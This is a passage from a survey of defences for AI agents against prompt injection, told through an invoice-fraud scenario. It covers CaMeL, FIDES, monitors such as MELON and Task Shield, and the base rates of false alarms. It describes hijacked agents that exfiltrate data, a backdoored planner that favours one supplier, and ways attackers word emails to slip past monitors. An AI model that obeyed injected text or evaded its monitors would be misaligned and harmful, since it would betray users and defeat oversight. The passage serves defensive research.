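The 40 bad drafts show more clearly where the certificates fail. In 24 of them, the agent tried to create an entry for a larger amount than the user had asked for, and the certificate either had no limit on the amount or had one too weak to stop it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led to an action that looked like an ordinary request to create a record. A draft does no harm until someone approves it, but a tired reviewer might approve a bad one.

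Zhu and Wang then applied stricter rules to the recorded runs. The rules would have rejected all 40 bad drafts but also cut the acceptable ones from 36 to 15. They wrote these rules after studying the failures, so the rules may work less well on new cases.

### When the model writes the wrong limits

The models were much better at recognising what kind of action a user wanted than at writing exact limits. In a separate test with 55 requests per model, they correctly identified the kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact resources only 18% to 58% of the time. This is a poor basis for preventing fraud like the invoice theft, where the kind of action was right but one detail was wrong.

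A person can review the limits before signing them, but South and colleagues warn that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, especially in longer policies. They also warn that an attacker could target the translating model with a prompt injection. Conseca and intent certificates reduce that risk by keeping untrusted text away from the step that sets the limits. But Alice's message contains no account numbers, so a system also needs trusted records to supply the one limit that would have stopped the thief.

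Errors in limits can also arise without a model. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the figure as 100.50. Software that read the figure in the wrong unit could set the limit a hundred times too high or too low.

Each further handover of a request between agents can introduce errors. The IETF's *Intent Security* (2026), a draft threat analysis, lists the gradual loss of constraints across handovers. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent should restate the limits precisely and ask the user or the first agent to approve them. The user's approval is safer than the first agent's, because an email may already have hijacked that agent.

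### When the user signs something vague

Under AP2, the shopping agent drafts the payment mandate, and a trusted display shows it to the user, Alice. The display stops the agent from showing her one mandate and getting her signature on another, but a hijacked agent can still draft a broad mandate, such as one that allows payments of up to 5,000 euros each to any payee for 30 days. Alice might sign it to avoid further interruptions.

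The FIDO Alliance describes a biometric step, such as a fingerprint, that the customer must complete before an agent can buy anything. A fingerprint is good evidence that the customer was present, but poor evidence that they considered what the limits would allow the agent to do.

Vague limits could also hurt Alice in a later dispute. Fourez expects the signed record to settle disputes quickly and fairly, but if Alice had signed a mandate for any payee, the record would show that the payment to the thief was within her limits. The specification leaves dispute resolution to others, so it doesn't determine whether she or her bank would bear the loss. A company could avoid much of this problem by refusing any mandate that lacks a list of payees.

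### When the agent states a false purpose

Some systems might ask the agent what an action is for. A hijacked agent can answer that it is paying an approved invoice, and a signature on that answer proves only that the agent gave it. In the invoice theft, the agent might not have to invent a reason, because the thief's email supplied one.

SPT-Txn, a draft submitted to the IETF, ties each token to one declared action on one resource. It does this because an agent with a standing role keeps all of that role's authority after an attacker hijacks it. The protection depends on who declares the action. If the hijacked agent is allowed to declare a payment to the attacker's account, it will get a token for that payment unless a separate policy forbids it.

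A stated purpose is safer when it comes from a source the agent can't change. The library in Agentic JWT records the agent's current step without asking the model what it is doing, and an intent certificate comes from the user's message. In both designs, the agent still makes choices within the limits, as it does in Verifiable Intent when it shops alone. There, a hijacked agent could buy the wrong goods from any approved merchant within the budget, sign the purchase with its own key and pass every check on the merchant and the amount. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that certificates alone can't stop an attack that changes only the details of an authorised high-risk action. Stopping it also requires tracking where each detail came from.

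## Protecting the goal while the agent runs

An agent with a signed purpose still makes choices within the limits of that purpose, and an email it reads can change those choices. Some defences restrict what untrusted text can influence, so it matters less if the text misleads the model. Others let the agent read and act freely but compare its behaviour with a reference for what it should be doing.

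Most of the evidence on both kinds comes from the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 user tasks set in a simulated office suite, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. After each run, software checks the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the agent did the user's task, the attacker's or both.

### A plan the email can't change

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle Alice's payment run as follows:

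1. A planning model receives Alice's request and descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes the whole job as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns the fact in a fixed form, such as an amount.
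4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels and then allows or refuses the call.

The program might look like this:

```python
approved = get_approved_invoices("this week")
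mail = read_mail("accounts")

for invoice in approved:
    copy = ask_quarantined_model("Find this invoice", invoice.number, mail)
    if copy.amount == invoice.amount:
        record = get_supplier(invoice.supplier)
        pay(account=record.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the thief's email. Even if the email takes complete control of that model, the result is a wrong value in `copy`, which could make the program skip a genuine invoice. The program has no line that edits a supplier's record, so the payment goes to the account already on file.

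The planning model might instead have written a program that takes the account number from the emailed invoice. The policy covers such cases. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that, in a money transfer, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. The interpreter would refuse the payment because the account number carries the email's label.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the property that CaMeL gives a single agent as control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. CaMeL's design guarantees this without relying on the model to resist malicious instructions, provided that the trusted inputs are trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the plan is a good one.

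Untrusted data can still choose between branches that the plan already contains. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. If Alice's company wants the agent to handle suppliers that change banks, the program needs a branch that edits a record when an email reports a new account. The thief's email would trigger that branch without breaking control-flow integrity. Only the policy on edits could then stop the theft, provided someone at the company has written one.

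Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a set of states and tests every path through them against rules about the order of steps. The company could require a phone call to the supplier before any payment to a changed account. If a path lacks the call, the checker returns that path to the planning model, which tries again. The checker only approximates loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

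### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass text to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents on GPT-5.2, each running CaMeL with no extra policies. An orchestrating agent had to get job applicants' details from a database agent, summarise them and have a notification agent send the summary on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The planning models of the first two agents never saw it, but the summary carried it into the orchestrator's message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as its user's request, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

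Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change the plan. They do not show how often people make such a request. The proof assumes that users can ask for one tool's result to be sent to another tool or agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model gets the instruction but not the contents of the variables, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool. Alice's accounts agent could then instruct the payment agent to pay the attached invoices without the text of any email reaching the payment agent's planning model.

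To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successes without CaMeL were against two older models, with success rates of 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. For recent models, then, the case for CaMeL depends more on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

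### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes CaMeL and FIDES as forms of Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans.

In FIDES, each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, the set of people who may read it. Anything made from two pieces of data gets the stricter label of each kind:

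$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (\max(i_1, i_2),\ R_1 \cap R_2), \qquad T < U$$

Here $i$ is the integrity label and $R$ is the set of readers. If Alice and Bob may read a contract, and Bob and Carol may read a price list, only Bob may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

Software outside the model checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential call, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted. A message is sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. A company can relax the first rule for particular arguments, so that an agent can send a summary of untrusted mail but can't take the recipient's address from that mail.

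On its own, the rule for payments would work like Biba's low-water-mark policy and stop the payment run as soon as the agent read an email from outside. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results. It stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, or ask a quarantined model a question about it and get an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. It might ask whether any email reports new bank details, and a policy could let it act on the answer. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, but the thief can still cause a false yes.

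Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's checks can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data never flow directly to a place where an outsider could read them. The proof assumes correct labels and a model that always gives the same output for the same input. It doesn't cover what an outsider might infer from the order of the tool calls, or whether the agent keeps its goal. The rule on consequential calls protects against hijacking, and how well it works depends on how accurate the labels are.

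In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. They had marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A real company has no list of future attacks to guide its labelling, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that a company would label its data correctly.

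### The cost in completed tasks

The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks that the GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
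| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES deliberately blocks these tasks, because an injection can also work by getting the agent to follow instructions in a file. CaMeL has a similar difficulty, since its planning model writes the program before the system reads any email. If a supplier's email says the invoice is on a website, Alice's agent can't fetch it unless the program already has a step for that.

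Better models reduce part of the drop in task completion. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 model and 41% with GPT-4o, mainly because o1 used the variables more reliably. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern with CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. Across five models and 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. Some of the drop will probably persist however good the models get, because no planner can write steps for information it hasn't seen and couldn't have expected.

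CaMeL adds more token overhead when the agent uses a small model. In tests reported in *CapLite* (2026), it let through 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an agent with no defence. CapLite, a design in which the model doesn't write its own security rules, stopped every attack, used 17,100 tokens per task and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. Under attack, three less strict defences had task completion rates 5.9 to 11.6 percentage points higher than CapLite's, but each let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

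A detector can also offer a better trade-off between security and usefulness. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that 17.5% of newly written attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. CaMeL cut this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With one of the detectors, 7.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so there were probably only about 40 cases, and small differences mean little. Still, a company might sensibly choose the detector for an agent that sorts newsletters and CaMeL for one that moves money.

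### False data in a sound plan

An attacker can leave the agent's plan unchanged and use false data to make it produce the wrong result. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, call this task tampering. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the shop's order record, which authorises 899.99 dollars. In the evidence, the buyer claims that the refund should be 1,074.99 dollars. If the agent believes this claim, it still settles the dispute but pays out too much.

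Zhang and colleagues built 90 such cases and varied how the attacker justified the same harmful result. The buyer might ask for the larger refund, invent a policy that adds repair costs, or claim that the system has already authorised the higher amount. Without a defence, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded across five models. Restricting tool calls to those the task needs only reduced this to 15.4%, because the agent needs to issue a refund. Another defence, which removes suspected injections from the text, reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%, but false claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

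A labelling system could stop the inflated refund if its policy required the amount to come from the order record. Someone could write that policy, because Zhang and colleagues tell the agent in every case which source is authoritative. But they point out that labels don't show whether the data a policy allows are true.

They distinguish a source that lacks authority over a decision from one that has authority but lies. The buyer has no authority over the size of the refund, so a false figure is an injection. The buyer is the proper source for why they want a refund, so a false reason is misinformation, which normally takes independent evidence to detect. A supplier is likewise the proper source for its own account number. If the thief has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, a message giving a false account number still comes from the proper source. Tracking the message's origin more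 carefully won't reveal the fraud, but phoning the supplier might.

### Comparing behaviour with a reference

Monitors don't require a fixed plan, so they avoid much of the loss in completed tasks that fixed plans cause. An agent can follow a supplier's directions to a website as long as the monitor classifies this as consistent with the job. The deviations a monitor misses depend largely on what it compares the agent's actions with.

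| Monitor | Reference | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Tasks extracted from the user's messages | A harmful step that seems to help with the task |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's stated objective | Work that the user requests but the agent's role excludes |
| MELON | What the agent does when the user's request is hidden | A lie that contains no instruction |
| Intent Profile detector | The agent's deployed purpose and limits | A harmful action that fits the agent's role |

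**Task Shield** uses a language model to list the user's tasks and to extract every instruction from later messages, tool results and proposed tool calls. It scores each instruction from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each of the user's tasks, then adds up the scores. Jia, Qin and colleagues (*The Task Shield*, 2024) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against the strongest of three attacks, it lowered the attack's success rate from 47.69% to 2.07% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%.

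The shield flags an instruction only when its total score is zero. In a payment run, an instruction to open the payroll file would probably score zero, but one to update a supplier's bank details before paying it could easily score more. Some requests also let outside text define the tasks. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list. The shield can confirm that an item is on the list but not that the user put it there.

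**AlignmentCheck** compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective as the agent runs, and flags signs of a hijacked goal, according to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) called such checks "still experimental", although Meta was already using the wider toolkit in production. AlignmentCheck may miss an attack if the agent is convinced that a supplier has changed banks and must be paid at a new account number, because that reasoning is consistent with Alice's objective.

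**MELON** (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects hijacking without a description of the goal. It is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends more on the attacker's text than on the user's request. At each step, MELON runs the model a second time with the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce similar tool calls, MELON stops the agent. In the invoice theft, the second run would probably also try to edit the supplier's record, because the thief's email contains that instruction.

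On GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80.41% to 68.04%. The second run roughly doubled the cost of calling the model. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks, all of which told the agent to find instructions elsewhere and carry them out. Zhu and colleagues regard such tasks as real security risks. They may be right, but the agent would still stop when a user asked it to work through their own online to-do list.

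Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed on three models. In 73% of them, the attacker succeeded through the agent's written reply, for example by having the agent persuade the user to buy something expensive. MELON missed these because it compares only tool calls. It could also miss a thief who sends an invoice with a new account number and no instruction. With Alice's request hidden, the model has no reason to pay anyone, so the two runs differ and MELON raises no alarm.

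The paper's title calls MELON provable. The proof concerns a version with $n$ different neutral prompts, whose chance of missing an attack is at most

$$e^{-2n(\mu_V - \theta)^2}$$

where $\mu_V$ is the average similarity between the two runs during an attack and $\theta$ is the alarm threshold. With 100 prompts, $\mu_V = 0.7$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the limit is about 0.03%. But the inequality holds only if the results for different prompts are independent and attacks score above the threshold on average. A thief whose text defeats one neutral prompt may well defeat the other 99. The 0.24% is a measured rate for the ordinary version, and it would hold only for similar attacks and models.

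### Detectors based on Intent Profiles

Copty and colleagues use the agent's Intent Profile as the reference, so their detector can flag user requests for work outside the agent's job. A language model first has to extract the profile, and anything it omits leaves a gap in what the detector can check.

They tested it on AgentDojo by running GPT-4o without defences and keeping 10,536 usable runs. Attackers planted text in all but 97 of these runs and succeeded in 2,480. Each monitor read the record of a run and scored how malicious it looked from 0 to 1. The monitors had to distinguish successful attacks from all other runs, including those in which the agent ignored the planted text.

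Copty and colleagues compared the scores using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of successful attacks that a monitor catches against the share of other runs it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen other run, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

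| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Raw agent configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| Record of the run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of successful attacks caught, both at a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, AlignmentCheck looks like the better choice, because the profile detector caught roughly 50 more successful attacks but raised about 640 more false alarms. A different threshold could improve that balance, since the profile detector did particularly well where false alarms were rare. A company would have to find the right threshold on its own data.

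Only 97 runs were free of planted text, so the test gives little evidence of how often either monitor would interrupt ordinary work. Most of the "false" alarms must have been on runs in which an attack failed, which a security team might want to know about anyway. The detector judged runs after they were complete, so if Alice's company used it that way, the alarm would come after the 4,800 euros had gone.

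Copty and colleagues built other tools that act earlier. One sorts requests into legitimate, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious before the agent acts. On 887 synthetic cases, its average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 79% with the profile and 45% with the raw policies and configuration. For out-of-scope requests, the scores were 76% and 8%. Another tool uses the profile to rewrite or block the agent's input. In simulated responses, it handled 66% of the malicious cases correctly, no better than an existing filter that had no profile. The profile's clearest benefit is in recognising work that the agent isn't supposed to do, which is a different problem from recognising an attacker.

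### Attackers who adapt

The success rates for these monitors were measured against fixed kinds of attack, such as a note headed "Important Messages" or an order to ignore previous instructions. A real attacker can study the defence and try again. The thief might get past MELON by writing that anyone paying this supplier's invoices should first update the supplier's account. That instruction applies only when the agent can see Alice's request for a payment run, which MELON hides during its check. The thief can get past Task Shield by describing the edit as a necessary part of the payment. A monitor that is itself a language model also reads the thief's words, so the email can include a message for the monitor.

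Rewording the email doesn't add a step to a CaMeL program, however many times the thief tries. The thief has to find a fault in the interpreter, the labels or the policy, or supply a false value that the policy allows. These are serious weaknesses, but the main advantage of limiting influence by design is that the company can look for them in advance, as it would in other software.

For the same reason, a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is no longer strong evidence that a defence works. No attack succeeded against a recent model on the original AgentDojo cases selected by *The Devil is in the Context*, with or without a defence. But Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers in large tests have broken every frontier model tested.

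### A model subverted in training

All of these defences take some things as trustworthy, usually including the model. Costa and colleagues, for example, assume the model is trusted. If training has taught CaMeL's planning model to favour one supplier, the model can write a program that pays that supplier first. Every label on the program is correct, because the program comes entirely from Alice's genuine request.

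CaMeL would still limit some of the damage. If an attacker has planted a backdoor that responds to a phrase in an invoice, the phrase reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools. A trigger in Alice's request or the system prompt would reach the planning model, but a policy outside the model could block a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier records.

A monitor may have the same fault as the agent it watches. Jia and colleagues used the same model for the agent and the shield, and Copty and colleagues tested GPT-4o as both the agent and all four monitors. A monitor built on another developer's model would be less likely to share a backdoor with the agent, but it might not catch favouritism that breaks no rule. A rule requiring the agent to pay invoices in order of due date would end the favouritism, but the company would have to think of it without knowing that the model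 had a favourite.

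## Whether intent can be verified, and what a failed check should do

If Alice's company tells its agent to pay invoices in order of due date, anyone with the payment log can later confirm whether it did. It is harder to confirm that the payments were what Alice wanted, because no log records what she had in mind. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue from this difference that systems shouldn't describe a user's intent as "verified". Their argument concerns the moment after an agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect:

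1. A check at that moment can ask whether the action follows the rules, and whether it does what the user wanted.
2. Someone can confirm the answer about rules afterwards. A system predicts that a payment will stay within budget, and the balance later shows whether it did.
3. Nobody can confirm the answer about the user's wishes, because the fact that would settle it is in the user's mind. Feedback is only indirect evidence, since people judge a decision partly by how it turned out and often tolerate results they didn't ask for.
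4. To call something verified is to say that someone has confirmed it.
5. So a system that reports "verified intent" is reporting an estimate.

Their main example is the Verifiable Intent payment standard. They do not object to its signed limits, but fear that its name will lead auditors and users to think it also verifies intent. They want systems to report a pass or fail on the rules and, separately, a score for intent that is openly uncertain.

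The third premise is too strong. If the company asks Alice whether she meant to pay a thief, her answer will leave little doubt, and courts regularly infer intent from evidence. The premise holds better when the user had no settled view. For example, Alice may not know whether she wanted next week's invoices paid early until she sees the discount. But the conclusion needs only a weaker premise. When the software decides, nobody has asked Alice about this payment, so it can only estimate her wishes.

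### The argument from Rice's theorem

Some papers reach a similar conclusion from computability theory. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, apply this to agents. Suppose a verifier could read any agent and always determine whether it would ever break its permissions. Someone could then give the verifier an agent instructed to simulate a certain computation and to delete the root directory only if the computation finishes. The verifier's answer would reveal whether the computation ever finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every computation, so the verifier can't exist.

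The proof shows that no checker can give a correct verdict in advance on every possible agent, assuming agents have unlimited time and memory. A company has an easier job, because it only has to check one agent on one payment run, which ends. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that a time limit makes such questions decidable, because a checker can run the program until the limit and see what it does. In the worst case, no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program. But the worst cases are programs written to defeat the checker. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, a 128-step test missed none of the programs known to be unsafe.

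A payment service can check each request as it arrives and refuse any that breaks a rule, without predicting the agent's run. Shi and colleagues object that a harmless-looking step may prepare a harmful one, and that predicting the later steps runs into the halting problem again. But a monitor that records earlier actions can often block the harmful step when it comes.

The theorem is also not specifically about intent. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies it to whether an agent stays within its refund limit, yet ordinary payment software can enforce that limit on every refund. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly points out that undecidability for an arbitrary AI doesn't stop anyone from building a particular one with guarantees from the start.

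Bhatia and Neuman say their case doesn't rest on Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that no general procedure can test for certain precisely defined properties, whereas they deny that intent has a precise definition. Limiting the run avoids the problem the theorem raises but doesn't meet their objection, because someone who watches a payment from start to finish can see exactly what the agent did and still not know whether Alice wanted it.

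### Limits that software can enforce exactly

The best reply to both arguments is that many of a user's wishes can be written as explicit limits. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce perfectly if it sees every action before the action takes effect. These include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. To enforce them, the gate needs only a record of past actions and, for the cap, a trusted clock. It can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it has to allow or block the payment before the confirmation could arrive. It can enforce a ban on emailing personal data to strangers only as well as personal data can be recognised.

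*NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates of this kind, reports a test with 288 attack cases. In 122 of them the agent tried to make a call containing the attacker's account number or password, and the gate blocked every one of those calls. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple checks that also helped the user. They raised the share of tasks completed by blocking actions that would have silently corrupted records and made the task impossible to finish.

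### Intent along a chain of agents

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) uses both explicit limits and estimates of intent in a design for US federal agencies whose agents pass work to one another. A central service, which is not a language model, signs a token for each delegation and enforces seven properties. Six have definite answers, such as whether permissions have only narrowed, whether a call is on the permitted list and whether an output is of a permitted type. Patil treats the seventh, whether the subtask preserves the original user's intent, as a matter of probability.

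The intent check has three layers. A filter looks for words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then checks whether the subtask contradicts the original goal. The system overrides a finding of contradiction if the subtask contains routine words such as "verify" and no suspicious ones. An attacker could exploit that override by describing a theft in routine words.

With an off-the-shelf model, the check caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks. Training the model on 190 examples raised this to 88.3%. In a separate test, the intent check alone caught 13% of carefully reworded attacks. The whole system stopped all 150 attacks in a benchmark of 516 scenarios, with no false alarms, but the checks on calls and outputs achieved the same result without the intent check. Patil acknowledges designing both the benchmark and the defence, and constructing each kind of attack so that some layer could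 catch it.

Patil argues that no deterministic method can classify intent without error unless people write their requests in a formal language. The evidence is eight ambiguous requests, and Rice's theorem serves only as an analogy. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean helping veterans or selling their details to insurers. The wording doesn't contain enough information to tell which, so a probabilistic method reading the same words couldn't tell either. It could only estimate how often such requests are innocent. In the invoice theft, the accounts agent might ask a payment agent to "pay the paper supplier 4,800 euros", and nothing in those words would reveal the thief.

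### Why most alarms would be false

A monitor can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. In an invented example, a company's agents perform a million actions, 100 of which are subverted. The monitor catches 95% of the subverted actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subverted | 95 | 5 | 100 |
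| Legitimate | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| Total | 20,093 | 979,907 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 19{,}998} \approx 0.47\%$$

The monitor wrongly flags 2% of legitimate actions, which produces about 210 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

The monitor is still informative, because a flag raises the chance that an action is subverted from 0.01% to 0.47%, a 47-fold increase. Whether that is useful depends on how flagged actions are checked. Software could compare the account number in each flagged payment with a trusted record using very little compute. A person who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 670 hours.

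Published tests rarely show this problem, because they contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They calculated that if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise about twelve false alerts for each true one. AlignmentCheck, running on an open model, had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be correct at that rate. A rate of 2% is 200 times the rate in the invented example. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports that when language models looked for hidden intentions in other models' answers, their precision also collapsed when only 5% of the answers contained one.

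### Thresholds and reversible actions

Someone has to decide how high a score must be before the system acts on it. Shi and colleagues divide a trust score by a risk score and use the result to decide whether to allow the action, ask the user or refuse. The risk score is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread.

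The ratings are hard to justify. Shi and colleagues apply their method to a case, reported in December 2025, in which an assistant on the Doubao AI phone tapped the screen so fast while trying to buy tickets that services such as WeChat and Alipay froze users' accounts. They give part of the assistant's plan a trust rating of 0.2 because the tapping looked robotic. They chose that number after the accounts had been frozen, and it is unclear whether anyone would have chosen it beforehand.

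Bhatia and Neuman would base the threshold mainly on whether the action can be undone, because that determines whether a mistake has any remedy. A simplified version of a rule in Ray shows how this might work. Ignoring effects on later steps, a gate should block an action when

$$p\,L > (1 - p)\,c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is a violation, $L$ is the loss if it goes ahead and $c$ is the cost of blocking a legitimate action. Suppose the monitor in the invented example flags a payment of 4,800 euros, so $p$ is 0.47%, and holding the payment while someone phones the supplier costs 10 euros. If nobody could recover the money from a thief, the expected loss from allowing the payment is about 23 euros, so the call is worth making. If the bank could recover all but 500 euros, the expected loss is about 2 euros, and it isn't. An irreversible payment of 50 euros wouldn't justify the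 call either, so the amount matters as well as reversibility.

The rule needs a reliable value for $p$. To get one, the company would have to compare past scores with what users actually wanted, but its evidence is mostly complaints and approvals. Bhatia and Neuman call this the calibration paradox. A very cautious threshold isn't safe either, because it produces constant approval requests, which people approve without reading.

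Even with agreed labels, calibration can fail. Ray tested 23 language-model judges on AgentDojo's task descriptions and set each threshold to let through no more than 5% of violations. With only 35 examples of violations, every judge ended up blocking everything. In a separate test on a running agent, a strict gate cut the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls and reduced task completion from 25% to 18%. Blocking also changes what an agent does next. In a comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it.

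### Passing a judgement to another company

Suppose Alice's agent asks a supplier's agent to reissue an invoice, and sends a token together with a score of 0.9 for how well the request matches Alice's wishes. The permissions in the token still apply, because the supplier's system can read and enforce the same limits. But the score loses most of its meaning, because the supplier's agent doesn't have the conversation behind it or know how the first agent weighed the evidence.

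Bhatia and Neuman see three options for the receiving agent. It can trust the score blindly. It can make its own judgement, usually without having seen Alice's request. Or it can ask for the evidence, which would expose one company's internal conversations to another. They conclude that a score without evidence is worse than no score if the agent trusts it blindly, because it looks like data that someone could check.

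Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, about 16% of its flags are correct, but if half are, 95% are correct. A company that receives only the flag can't tell which figure applies. A detector may also stop working in a new setting. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent records, and found that none did better than chance on another benchmark, AgentDojo.

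SentinelAgent avoids the problem by having one service oversee the whole chain. Two companies that don't share such a service can't do this, and many companies lack an overview of their own agents. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents.

Bhatia and Neuman propose that a score should pass from one company to another only with a cryptographic summary of the evidence for it, though they don't know whether such a summary is possible without leaking private data or losing its meaning. They conjecture that trust can't be transferred without its evidence. Lenders use credit scores without seeing a borrower's full history, which seems to contradict this, but they can compare the scores with later defaults. The supplier can't test Alice's score of 0.9 this way if nobody can confirm intent afterwards.

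### The lost deposit

A check that works correctly can still leave the user worse off. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user asks an assistant to secure a rental flat. The assistant may pay a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application isn't completed, and may send only the documents the application requires. It pays the deposit and contacts the letting agency's AI agent. Because of a stale permission or a malicious prompt, that agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor detects the violation and ends the job. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and receives only a generic error message.

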